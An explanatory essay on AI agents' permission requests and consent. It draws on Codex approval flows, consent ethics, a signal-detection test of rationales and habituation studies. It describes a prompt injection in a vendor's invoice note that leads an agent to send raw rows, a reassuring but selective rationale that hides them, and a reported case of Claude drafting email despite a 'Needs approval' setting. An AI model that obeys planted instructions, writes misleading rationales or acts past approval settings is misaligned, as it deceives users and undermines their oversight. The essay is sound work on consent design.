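# Can AI-Written Justifications for Requested Permissions Support Meaningful Human Consent?

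## How apps and AI agents ask for permission

A permission request is a question software asks a person before using their data or acting on their behalf. A phone app might ask to use the camera, and a website might ask for the visitor's location. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by acting on files, accounts, websites or other software. It may ask to run a command, spend money or send a message.

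Many permission requests include a rationale, the requester's own explanation of why it wants the permission. App developers write theirs before release, and every user reads the same text. An AI agent can write one when it makes the request, for the one person who will answer. That rationale might tell the person something they need to know, or it might only make them more likely to grant the permission the agent wants.

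Every permission request has a requester, such as an app or AI agent, and an object, which is either a resource (the contact list) or an action (sending a file). The request can appear at installation, at first launch, or partway through a task. The platform is the operating system, browser or agent product that displays the request and enforces the answer. It provides part of the wording, and the requester may supply the rest. The user chooses from a set of answers, each of which can last for a single use, for a session, or until someone changes the setting.

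### Phones and browsers

Android apps once requested all their permissions at installation, and users had to grant every one or abandon the installation, as Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) describe in *Explanation Beats Context*. In October 2015, Android 6.0 introduced runtime permissions, which apps request during use, for access to sensitive data and functions. These became mandatory for all new apps and app updates about three years later.

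To request a permission, an Android app calls a system function, and Android shows a standard dialog. The dialog names a group of related permissions, so a single dialog covers both reading and writing contacts. The developer chooses whether to ask at launch or when a feature first needs the data. The developer also decides whether to add a rationale and how to design and word it. The rationale can appear before Android's dialog, after it, or only once the user has refused.

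Elbitar and colleagues ran 7,998 popular free apps automatically and recorded 2,569 runtime permission requests. About 70% appeared at launch, though the method tended to catch those more easily than later ones. Developers included a rationale with only 16% of the requests, and gave an actual reason in roughly half of these. In the rest, they wrote only that the app needed the permission to run normally, or words to that effect.

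In Apple's iOS, the permission dialog shows the system's own question and, underneath it, the purpose string, a short text in which the developer gives a reason for the request. A browser's permission dialog names the site and the access it is requesting, such as location or notifications, but doesn't include any text written by the site. Any explanation from the site has to appear on the page before the site triggers the dialog.

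In all of these designs, the platform controls the main wording of each request. A developer can write a vague or false purpose string but cannot change the word "camera" in the system's text. The set of possible requests is also small, and users see the same few repeatedly: storage, location, camera, phone, contacts and microphone. An answer usually holds until the user changes it in the settings, although both phone systems now offer one-time grants for some kinds of data.

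### One agent approval, step by step

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office work. A user gives an agent a batch of supplier invoices to reconcile and says that the results are to go to an outside auditor, "summary totals only". The user sets this limit on what the agent may do with three words in an instruction, without ticking any boxes.

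The agent then makes a series of tool calls. A tool call is an agent's request for software to perform one specific action with exact arguments, such as sending a named file to a named address. The language model produces the call as text, and conventional software carries it out. Here the agent opens the invoices and reads a note from a vendor. The note contains a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions that an attacker has planted in material the agent will read. The agent follows these instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.

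Whether an agent asks before acting depends on the product. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, is a convenient example because OpenAI documents the permission exchange message by message. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls that work together. A sandbox restricts what the agent's commands can technically reach, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. In the Auto preset, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands in the working folder without asking. It needs approval to edit anything outside that folder or to run a command that uses the network.

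Under those settings, an agent could create report.csv without asking and would first request permission before sending it. In read-only mode, which OpenAI recommends for folders without version control, the agent would have to ask before creating the file. That earlier prompt might serve the user better, because a request to change a file can show the proposed contents, including the raw rows.

When the agent reaches a call that needs approval, the software holds it. OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness* describes how the server sends a request to the user's interface and pauses the agent's turn. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists optional fields in a request to run a shell command, including the command, the folder in which it would run and a reason.

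So the user in the invoice case learns that the agent wants to send report.csv to the auditor. Nothing looks wrong, because the user allows the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. An agent might add the rationale "Sends the reconciled report to the auditor, as you asked", and a user who checked that sentence against the prompt would find it accurate, but the raw rows would still be sent. Hossain and colleagues attribute the difficulty to missing evidence. The reviewer needs to know what the user originally allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. By their account, conventional prompts show only part of the pending action and omit the other two kinds of evidence.

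Codex lets the user answer a proposed file change in four ways: accept, accept for the session, decline or cancel. Commands have a fifth option, which accepts the command and also amends the policy on which commands may run. One click can therefore create a standing rule, which is a decision made in advance about a class of future actions.

In the last step, the software runs the approved command and records it as completed or failed. If the request was refused, it records the refusal and runs nothing. A person who presses "accept for session" on the auditor prompt has probably thought about only one file, but the approval can apply to more than that file.

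The same send can also produce quite different permission requests, depending on how the agent carries it out. If the agent uses a connector (a link to an outside service such as email), Codex may prompt the user to accept, decline or cancel the connector's action. If it uses a shell command, the prompt shows the command text and may include a reason. If the sandbox's network control blocks the command, the prompt identifies the destination host and protocol, and OpenAI warns interface designers not to rely on the command as a meaningful preview. A person could approve a connection to the auditor's server without seeing the attachment's name. Codex also groups simultaneous network requests to the same destination, so one answer may release several waiting actions.

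### Which words the agent writes

The stated reason is the most obvious part of a Codex permission prompt that the agent writes. OpenAI instructs the model to include one short sentence explaining why it needs wider permissions whenever it asks to run a command outside the sandbox. Codex can show the user this sentence as the justification for the request, and no developer at OpenAI has read it beforehand.

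Less obviously, the agent also writes much of what looks like plain fact in the prompt, since it chooses both the command and the file name. If the agent had named its attachment summary_totals.csv, the prompt would have accurately shown an argument of a real tool call, and the name would still have reassured the user. Showing the exact call guards against a misleading paraphrase of the action, but the agent still chooses the labels inside the call.

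Some of the text in permission prompts is written by a different model from the one doing the work, or by the same model under different conditions. Traut's *Added model summary and risk assessment for commands that violate sandbox policy* describes a change to Codex that passed a blocked command back to the model for a summary, a risk level and a risk category such as data deletion. The request went into a fresh conversation so that the existing one could not influence the answer, and if no answer came within five seconds, the user got the ordinary prompt. A fresh conversation would keep the vendor's planted note away from the model that writes the summary. But it would presumably also keep away the user's instruction about totals, and without that instruction the model would see nothing wrong with the send.

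### What changes when the requester is an agent

An app developer knows before release that the app will need the camera. An AI agent chooses its actions during the task, so its maker and user often cannot know in advance what it will need permission to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds on this contrast, drawing on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Research on Android permissions dealt with access to protected resources, whereas a coding agent may ask to run a command it has just selected. The developer must then judge both what the command would do and whether it belongs to the task. The practitioners said they understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, such as outputs, changes and logs, and were less sure about activity they could not see.

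The range of actions is also open-ended. OpenAI lists five kinds of Codex request that would normally pause for a human: commands that need to leave the sandbox, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, certain connector calls, and visits to a new website in the browser. But a command can do anything a computer can do. Operating system developers can write a careful sentence about the microphone, test it on users and translate it, but they can't do that for every possible line of shell script.

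Showing users the command does not solve this. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 involved approval prompts that showed a command but not its effects on the user's files. Long one-line commands are hard to interpret, and short ones can be just as hard. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A plain-language explanation is useful here, unlike a purpose string that says only that a camera app needs the camera.

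The third change concerns the rationale. Elbitar and colleagues could collect app rationales by running the apps, because the sentences were already written and would be the same for the next user. An agent writes its rationale when it asks for permission, so it can refer to the auditor, to the deadline the user mentioned an hour ago, or to the user's own phrasing. No purpose string can be that specific, and most app rationales lacked specificity. But this also means that an outside reviewer has no fixed text to inspect, and that the wording can vary with whatever the agent has learned about the user.

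### How agents ask in 2026

AI agents now commonly ask people for approval at runtime. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed the field as of April 2026, covering 21 agent systems in production use, 26 security plugins and 59 papers. Fifteen of the 21 systems had some form of runtime approval. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders or networks an agent may reach, and 14 let users write rules for the agent's behaviour.

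Wang and colleagues argue from this that agent security needs people to stay involved. They make a strong case that a user's instruction is rarely precise enough for a second model to check every action against it, and that some of the missing information exists only in the user's head. Their claim that the spread of approval prompts is a natural experiment validating human participation is weaker, because companies may ship prompts because they are easy to build or because a click moves some of the responsibility to the user. Wang and colleagues themselves describe current human participation as broken.

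Their survey is most useful for its detail on the prompts. Most of the 15 systems ask about a single command or call, though some ask about a whole plan or a set of code changes. Some ask before every action, others only when the agent tries to cross the edge of its sandbox or when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns. What the person gets to see varies a great deal:

| What the prompt shows | Where Wang and colleagues found it | What a person can judge from it |
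|---|---|---|
| A bare question, such as "Allow this action?" | ChatGPT Actions, Manus | Almost nothing |
| The raw command or call | Claude Code, most plugins | The action, if the person can read commands |
| The command and an explanation of its risk | Gemini CLI when it seeks wider access, Microsoft Agent Framework | Why the action counts as risky |
| The changes to a file, line by line | Claude Code for file edits, Devin for code review | The exact edit |
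| An outline of the plan | Devin | The general course, with little detail on single steps |
| A summary that opens into detail | Cursor's administrator controls, GitHub Copilot's agent mode | As much as the person chooses to open |

Less common kinds of request get more detailed displays. File changes are shown line by line and plans are outlined, while the everyday prompt about a single command usually shows little besides the command. Wang and colleagues did not count how many systems add a reason written by the agent. Their closest category, risk explanations, does not distinguish text written by a model from text a programmer wrote in advance.

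The choices users are given matter as much as how the request is displayed. Some products let them only allow or deny an action. Most commonly, users can also make an approval last for the session or permanently. Wang and colleagues found that the usual permission boundary in production systems could widen during a session but not narrow. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets users edit an action's parameters before approving it, and Devin accepts written comments on its plans. These options would let the invoice user swap the attachment or reply that the auditor should get only totals, which would be more useful than refusing.

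Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, studied permission systems from the user's side. They reviewed 21 proposed systems, most of them academic, and tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. For each system, they examined how users state what they allow, how the software turns that into a working policy, and how it enforces that policy.

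Most of the 21 proposals try to avoid asking users to approve or deny actions as they come up, and only three rely on users to do this. Six let users write rules in ordinary language, and five predict a policy from context, such as the task the user has typed, without the user's input on the rules. Four of the five commercial agents at least sometimes asked users to approve or deny actions as they came up. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that fell under a permission policy, and users could not grant it in advance.

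In ChatGPT's agent mode, by contrast, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that the agent operates. The agent opened Gmail there without asking, although ordinary chat required permission for the same access. Someone who used both modes might reasonably assume that the permission requirement applied in both.

The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected for email drafts, Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log listed the action as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner attribute this to automatic review, in which a model decides in place of the user. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. When they asked Claude why it had done this, it answered that it had inferred permission from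 their prompt. The finding seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' statement that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. Michael and Roesner used the products, while Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation, which would not have revealed an unannounced exception.

Most of the commercial agents let users change or revoke a permission later. They did better here than the research proposals, only six of which clearly allowed it. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that works on the user's files, was an exception. Once a session had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the user could not withdraw it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the history and still had it when the user reopened them. A warning in the product's own permission dialog had suggested that starting a new task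 would end the access, so the parts of a request that the agent does not write also need checking.

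## What meaningful consent requires, and how to test whether a reason informs

Suppose a Claude Cowork user reads that a new task will end the agent's access to a folder, and then grants the access. The user has made a clear choice, but it is much less clear that they have consented to access that continues in old sessions. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers argued over similar cases long before permission dialogs existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts how informed consent became the dominant doctrine in clinical practice during the twentieth century, replacing an older ethos in which the doctor knew best. Many of the ideas people now apply to permission dialogs come from that medical debate.

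### Understanding, freedom and authorisation

Medical writers usually divide informed consent into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the act of consent. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) think this widely accepted list makes a poor definition because it reflects the concerns of hospitals and malpractice courts, which need to establish what the doctor told the patient. A physician about to have a familiar operation can give well-informed consent even if nobody has disclosed anything. Disclosure matters because most people need it to understand what they are consenting to.

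Their own definition has four conditions. The patient must substantially understand the proposal, be substantially free of control by others, act intentionally, and authorise a professional to go ahead. Understanding and freedom from control need only be substantial because nobody understands everything about an operation or decides without any outside influence.

Authorisation is the condition that a permission prompt can most easily fail to meet. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, someone who authorises an action knowingly takes on some responsibility for it and gives another party the authority to carry it out. A patient who goes along with a treatment because the doctor has ordered it has submitted to it without authorising it. A person who clicks "accept" because a dialog is in the way may be doing the same. Authorisation can be broad, though, so "accept for the session" can be meaningful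 consent from someone who understands how much it covers and wants that.

Faden and Beauchamp also describe another sense of the term, effective consent, which is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, regardless of what the person was thinking. In their example, nineteen-year-old Carol agrees, after long discussion, to give a kidney to her twin sister. Her choice is fully autonomous, but the state sets the age of consent to surgery at twenty-one, so her consent isn't effective. Consent can also be effective without being autonomous, as in hospitals where staff sometimes talk of "consenting the patient" and mean getting a signature.

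An approval click is effective consent in this sense because it satisfies the agent product's rule, but the record of the click cannot show whether the user authorised the action in the fuller sense.

A rationale mainly relates to understanding, but it can also recommend an action, which the five elements leave out. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Informed Consent*, gives a longer list from Beauchamp and Childress that separates the professional's recommendation of a plan from the disclosure of material information. An agent's request is also a recommendation, because the agent has already chosen the action. The single sentence that comes with the request often has to serve as both recommendation and disclosure.

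### Consent to a description

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001) points out in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that people consent to an action as described, not to the action itself. Their consent doesn't automatically extend to other descriptions of the same action, to its consequences or to its finer details. For example, someone can agree to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean, and so without agreeing to receive that news.

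O'Neill's *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) gives a starker example from Alder Hey, an English hospital. Parents there had consented to the removal of tissue and later objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. O'Neill holds that, as a point of logic, the parents were right, even though organs consist of tissue.

The invoice case from the previous section has the same structure. The user agrees to "send report.csv to the auditor". Sending report.csv is the same event as sending the raw invoice rows, but the user has consented to it only under the first description. O'Neill adds that when a description is "economical with the truth", the consent may be misdirected and fail to justify the action. So even when a rationale is entirely accurate, the agent may still lack consent for what it does.

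A useful description in a permission request gives the facts on which this user's decision depends. The invoice user needs to know about the raw rows, but not the file's size or checksum. Adding more detail does not always help. Any description can be made more specific without end, and O'Neill argues that long forms full of precise propositions protect administrators better than they protect patients.

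Faden and Beauchamp base the importance of consent on autonomy. O'Neill thinks that writers use "autonomy" in too many senses for it to justify consent requirements, and that consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices as much as independent ones. O'Neill values these procedures because they give reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. The disagreement matters when someone approves out of mere deference, because Faden and Beauchamp would say that person has authorised nothing. On either account, though, the invoice user has not consented to sending the raw rows.

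### The European legal definition

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines consent in Article 4(11) as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The data subject, the person the data is about, must make a statement or take a clear affirmative action to show that they agree to the processing of their personal data.

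Article 7 also requires the organisation to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. If the request forms part of a longer written declaration, it must stand out from the rest and use plain language. People may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. Anyone judging whether consent was free must consider whether a company made its service depend on consent to processing that the service doesn't need.

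This wording of Article 4(11) is still current. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, lists a new definition of personal data and several added definitions, but no change to Article 4(11). The amendments are not yet law. The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the European Parliament had not settled its own position by the next day.

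Many approvals of agent actions will fall outside this definition. The GDPR covers personal data, and a command that compiles a program may not touch any. When an agent processes personal data, consent is only one of six lawful grounds, and the company responsible may rely on another, such as a contract. The data may also include other people's information, such as the names of suppliers' employees in the invoice rows, and the user cannot consent for them by clicking. O'Neill raises the same difficulty about medicine, where patients routinely tell doctors about their relatives' illnesses without asking the relatives.

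The definition is still a useful standard for what a request should contain. According to a GDPR recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the regulation's articles, a person giving informed consent should know at least who is responsible for the processing and what its purposes are. Most of the Android requests that Elbitar and colleagues recorded had no rationale, although some developers may have stated their purposes elsewhere, such as in a privacy policy.

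### Informing, persuading and manipulating

A rationale can help someone understand a request, but it can also be used to control their answer. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), distinguish persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Persuasion appeals openly to reasons, which the other person can weigh and reject. Manipulation is hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how a person makes decisions, and it works best when that person doesn't notice. Informing only adds a fact relevant to the decision and leaves the person to draw the conclusion.

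Suppose the invoice agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor and could attach any of three rationales (the wording is invented). One is true and relevant: "report.csv contains the totals and 340 raw invoice rows. You asked for totals only." This informs the user, who will probably refuse, so an informative reason may well lower the number of approvals. If the agent added that the auditor had asked for the rows behind the March figure, it would also be persuading the user. That would be legitimate if the claim were true, because the user set the limit and can lift it after weighing the auditor's request.

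Another rationale is true but selective: "Sends the reconciled report to the auditor, as you asked." It doesn't mention the rows. If somebody chose the wording to hide them, it is manipulative by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's standard. The attacker who planted the note in the vendor's invoice meant to deceive, but the model may have just summarised its task, as it would have for a harmless file. Either way, the user sees a reassuring sentence and no sign that anything is missing.

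The last rationale is polite but empty: "I need your approval to complete this step. Thank you for your patience!" Psychologists call this a placebic reason because it has the form of a reason but no relevant content. It contains no lie, and whether it is manipulative is debatable, since people can plainly see the courtesy. But if it makes them more likely to approve, that can't be because they learned anything about the file.

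Reading the sentence alone will therefore not always show which kind of influence it is. That also depends on what the sentence omits, and perhaps on the intention behind it, which is hard to establish for a language model. It is easier to measure how the sentence affects people's decisions.

### A measure of whether a reason informs

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study how well observers pick out faint signals, offers such a measure. An experimenter prepares a mixture of proper requests, which the user ought to grant, and improper ones. Some participants see them with a rationale and others without. Let H be the share of proper requests that people grant and F the share of improper requests that they grant. Then:

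d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal (bell) curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the area to its left. So z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1.

The formulas come from a simple model of the decision. Each request gives the person an impression of how acceptable it is. Impressions vary, but those of proper requests are higher on average by d′ standard deviations. The person grants a request whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off. If zero is halfway between the two averages and the cut-off is at c, then z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c.

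Discrimination, d′, measures how well people tell proper requests from improper ones. When d′ is zero, they grant both equally often. The criterion, c, measures permissiveness. The more negative c is, the more strongly a person leans towards granting requests.

A reason informs people if it raises d′, their ability to tell requests they should approve from those they should refuse. If c, their threshold for approving, falls and d′ doesn't change, the reason has only made them more permissive. The numbers below are invented to show the difference.

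| | H: proper requests granted | F: improper requests granted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | .80 | .40 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Reason A | .90 | .20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Reason B | .92 | .62 | 1.10 | −0.86 |

Compared with people who see no reason, people who see reason A grant more of the proper requests and half as many of the improper ones. Their ability to tell the two apart (d′) nearly doubles, while their permissiveness hardly changes. People who see reason B grant more of both kinds. Their d′ is within 0.01 of that of people who see no reason, a negligible difference, but their threshold for granting a request is much lower.

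The overall grant rate can hide this. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 requests are proper, which seems plausible for an agent that mostly does its job. People then grant 780 requests without a reason, 865 with reason A and 905 with reason B. A company that tracked only approvals would call both reasons a success and prefer B. But those approvals include 20 improper requests without a reason, 10 with reason A and 31 with reason B. If half of all requests were improper, reason A would lower the grant rate from 60% to 55%.

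Reason B might still be worth having. Compared with no reason, it prevents 114 mistaken refusals per 1,000 requests but adds 11 mistaken approvals. That is a good trade if a mistaken approval takes a few seconds to undo, and a terrible one if it sends confidential invoices to a stranger. The right cut-off therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which d′ does not measure. Better discrimination still helps at any cut-off. In this model, people who saw reason A could loosen their cut-off until they granted 92% of proper requests, as with reason B, and would then grant about 24% of improper ones instead of 62%.

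Several of the phone studies discussed later asked people how informed they felt, but such reports cannot replace this measurement. A person sees the information on the screen but has no way of noticing what is missing. The invoice user who reads "as you asked" and remembers asking has good grounds for feeling informed. The Alder Hey parents may also have felt informed until they learned what the hospital had removed. Reason A, reason B, or a polite sentence with no information in it could each make people feel more informed.

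The test most needs realistic rationales, meaning those an agent would actually write for its improper requests. An experimenter who instead writes a frank warning for each one will see d′ rise but learn little about agents, whose improper requests may come with rationales as reassuring as those for proper ones. The test also needs many improper requests. With only 20 judgements of them in each condition, an F of .40 means eight approvals and an F of .20 means four, a difference that could easily be chance. If people grant every proper request or refuse every improper one, z is infinite and the analyst has to apply a correction.

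### Can consent work at scale?

The experiment assumes that people can give each request some thought. Daniel Solove, in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), argues that they cannot do this for decisions about their data, even with excellent notices. Too many organisations collect data about each person for anyone to deal with them one by one. The harm also tends to come later, when somebody combines pieces of data that each looked harmless, so even a careful decision about one piece can miss it. An agent's steps can also look harmless one at a time and cause harm together, as they do in the invoice case.

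In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), Barocas and Nissenbaum describe a dilemma in writing notices. A short, plain notice leaves out the details that would change people's minds, and a notice that includes them is too long and technical for people to absorb. An agent's one-sentence rationale is closer to the short notice. O'Neill had similarly concluded, in the case of genetic databases, that the matters people must decide had become too numerous and complex, and that more information, regulation and fine print would not help.

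European legislators are trying to reduce the number of consent requests. White reports that the Commission, in drafting the Omnibus, said it wanted to limit "consent fatigue". Its proposed Article 88a, reproduced by EDRi, would let people refuse access to personal data on their devices with a single click, and a company they refused could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. Article 88b would let a browser send the person's choice automatically. The Council would instead update the ePrivacy Directive so that websites need no consent for some purposes, such as measuring their audience. Any of these changes would spare people some requests, but none would make the remaining requests easier to judge.

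These criticisms apply most strongly to a system that asks people to approve everything. Consent may still work if it is reserved for the few decisions that merit it. Barocas and Nissenbaum themselves allow for this, arguing that consent works in medicine because professional duties and institutions already rule out most of what could go wrong, which leaves the patient only a limited question to answer. Faden and Beauchamp likewise accept that many routine, low-risk decisions belong to the physician alone, and that a patient can autonomously hand over all medical decisions. For an agent, the sandbox and the user's standing rules would have to provide similar protection.

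O'Neill gives the most practical version of this reply. People should get a limited amount of accurate, relevant information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw consent. Under these conditions, a patient who stops reading has judged the information sufficient, and nobody has deceived them.

This applies to agents only in part. People ask for more detail when something in the first layer makes them wonder, and "Sends the reconciled report to the auditor" gives them no reason to. If the agent also writes the further layers, they may just offer more of the same account. A user can withdraw access to a folder if the product allows it, but can't recall an email once the auditor has it, just as a surgeon, in O'Neill's example, can't put back an appendix. The case for limited consent is therefore strongest when the few questions that remain concern actions the user can't undo,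 and when the facts in the first layer come from a source other than the agent.

### What the measure leaves out

A rise in d′ shows that people decide better, but not necessarily that they understand what they are deciding. If a reliable reviewer marked every request "approve" or "refuse", people who followed the advice would have a high d′ even if they had no idea what the agent was about to do. By Faden and Beauchamp's standard, they would have authorised the action only in the broad sense of trusting the reviewer. An experimenter can test understanding by asking participants afterwards what was in the file or who would receive it.

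H and F do not measure whether consent is voluntary. Refusing a request in an experiment has no consequences, but at work it may mean abandoning a half-finished task an hour before a deadline, or explaining to a manager why the job isn't done. A person in that position can recognize that a request is improper and approve it anyway. In the data this looks like permissiveness, and H and F alone cannot show whether a friendly sentence or a lack of alternatives lowered the cut-off. Letting the user edit the action would help with a lack of alternatives, but a better rationale would not.

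The calculation also requires someone to label each request as proper or improper. In the invoice case, the user's instruction determines the label, but in other cases people can reasonably disagree. For example, an agent looking for one receipt might ask to search a whole mailbox, which some people would find sensible and others intrusive. If the experimenter's labels reflect the cautious view, participants who are comfortable granting broader access will appear to be bad at telling proper requests from improper ones, when they merely have different preferences.

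Researchers can restrict the test to clear cases, such as an action that breaks an explicit instruction, but the results may not carry over to the doubtful requests where a reason would be most useful. They can also let each participant set the standard, by showing that person the full facts after the decision and asking whether they would still grant the request. This comes closer to what consent is meant to protect, but it takes much longer, and people may defend a choice they have already made.

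## How repeated requests wear down attention

Participants in a discrimination experiment read each request because the experimenter asks them to judge it. The invoice user may see the same request close to a deadline, after 39 others that afternoon, and click before finishing the sentence. Although the rationale might have raised d′ in the experiment, it can't inform a user who hasn't read it.

In psychology, habituation is a weakening response to something seen repeatedly. People habituate to permission prompts by paying less attention to each one as similar prompts accumulate. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with little review after receiving many of them. Habituation is one likely cause, but tiredness and hurry can have the same result.

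### Attention to Android's permission list

Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), studied the all-or-nothing installation page that Android used before runtime permissions. They used a model in which people must notice a warning, understand it, believe it and care about it before it can change what they do, so a failure at any step makes the later ones irrelevant. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users online, and a month later they watched and interviewed another 25 in a coffee shop.

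In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. Because people tend to overstate their caution, the researchers also had each interviewee find and install a coupon app while thinking aloud, then asked what the previous page had shown. Of the 24 interviewees who had installed apps on their own before, four had looked at the permissions. Ten had not looked but knew that the page listed them, and ten did not know that the list existed.

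People who noticed the list did not necessarily understand it. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Those who said they had looked at permissions averaged 30% correct, compared with 19% for the others. In the interviews, people read the permissions of an app they used and then said whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 were right, which is no better than guessing.

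Three people interviewed by Felt and colleagues said they had stopped reading permissions. Another had worried about location access until she saw how many of her apps requested it. The researchers suggest that such users might have experienced warning fatigue, though the evidence is only a few recollections. They also found that headings on the permissions page, such as "Personal information", were so broad that people thought they were granting dangerous access to almost every app. This left little reason to study any one request.

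Some people did pay attention to permissions, and five of the 25 interviewees could describe an app they had rejected because of them. Felt and colleagues suggested hiding low-risk permissions and giving developers space to justify the others. But the justifications would have appeared beside the permission list, which ten of the 24 people had never noticed.

### Consent dialogs and browser warnings

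Felt and colleagues asked people about their habits, whereas Böhme and Köpsell (2010) looked for signs of habit in behaviour, in a field experiment reported in *Trained to accept?* They showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. Polite requests lowered the rate of consent, although social psychologists had found that politeness makes people more likely to comply. Button labels that presented the decision as voluntary also lowered it.

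Users were more likely to accept a consent dialog when it looked like an end-user licence agreement, the legal text that people must usually accept before using a program. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that these agreements have trained people to accept anything similar without reading it. They used response times and visits to the online help to distinguish careful answers from automatic ones. Their data suggested that politeness had a small positive effect, but the stronger effect of automatic responding outweighed it.

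The experiment varied the dialog, not how many licence agreements each person had accepted before, so the idea that those agreements trained people to accept is an inference. Another possible explanation is that some users refused because they read the button label and learned from it that the decision was voluntary.

Browser warnings give a more favourable picture of users. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), analysed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to people who shared usage data with the browser makers. A malware or phishing warning tells the user that a site may infect the computer or steal a password. A certificate warning appears when the browser can't confirm that it has reached the genuine site. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that users dismissed in order to continue to the site:

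| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed five of the six warnings. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct. Certificate warnings often came from harmless mistakes by website operators, and according to earlier research that Akhawe and Felt cite, a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered one by mistake. The warnings also differed in design and in the number of clicks needed to pass them, so false alarms may not fully explain why people obeyed some warnings more often than others.

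Comparing Chrome's certificate warnings with one another removes most of those design differences. The most common type, for certificates from an untrusted issuer, made up 56% of the total, and users clicked through 82% of these warnings. Warnings for expired certificates made up 18%, and users clicked through 57%. Users had clicked through about half of the untrusted-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. But the comparison covers only three types of warning, so something other than frequency could explain the difference, such as users' surprise at seeing a warning on a site that had worked the day before.

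Chrome's certificate warning also had a "Help me understand" button, which users clicked on 1.6% of the warnings. O'Neill's proposal for medical consent, a short statement with an easy way to get more information, depends on people getting that information when they need it. Chrome users rarely opened the extra explanation, even though the warning filled the whole page.

### What repetition does

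The usual psychological explanation is that the brain forms a model of something when a person first sees it and automatically compares later sightings with that model. If they match, the person relies on the remembered version and responds less, without deciding to ignore what they see. People may therefore treat a dangerous prompt the same way they treated fifty harmless ones that looked like it.

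Attention starts to wear down quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues recorded brain activity while people looked at security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with later exposures.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains and tracked the eye movements of 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day, participants saw the same 20 warnings four times each, mixed with other images, and rated how severe each warning was. Activity in visual areas of the brain declined with repetition. People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and about 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Including images that participants had not seen before let the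 researchers separate habituation from general tiredness.

People in a scanner risk nothing by looking away, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students chose three apps to install and rank from an app store on their own Android phones. They did not know that the researchers had built the store. The researchers told them to reject any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time, or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on this rule before starting.

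The students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, and more than a third of the warnings included a forbidden permission. Among students whose warnings kept the same design, the refusal rate for forbidden permissions fell from 87% to 55% over the three weeks. They knew the rule and the warnings stated the permissions in plain language, so a lack of information probably did not cause the decline.

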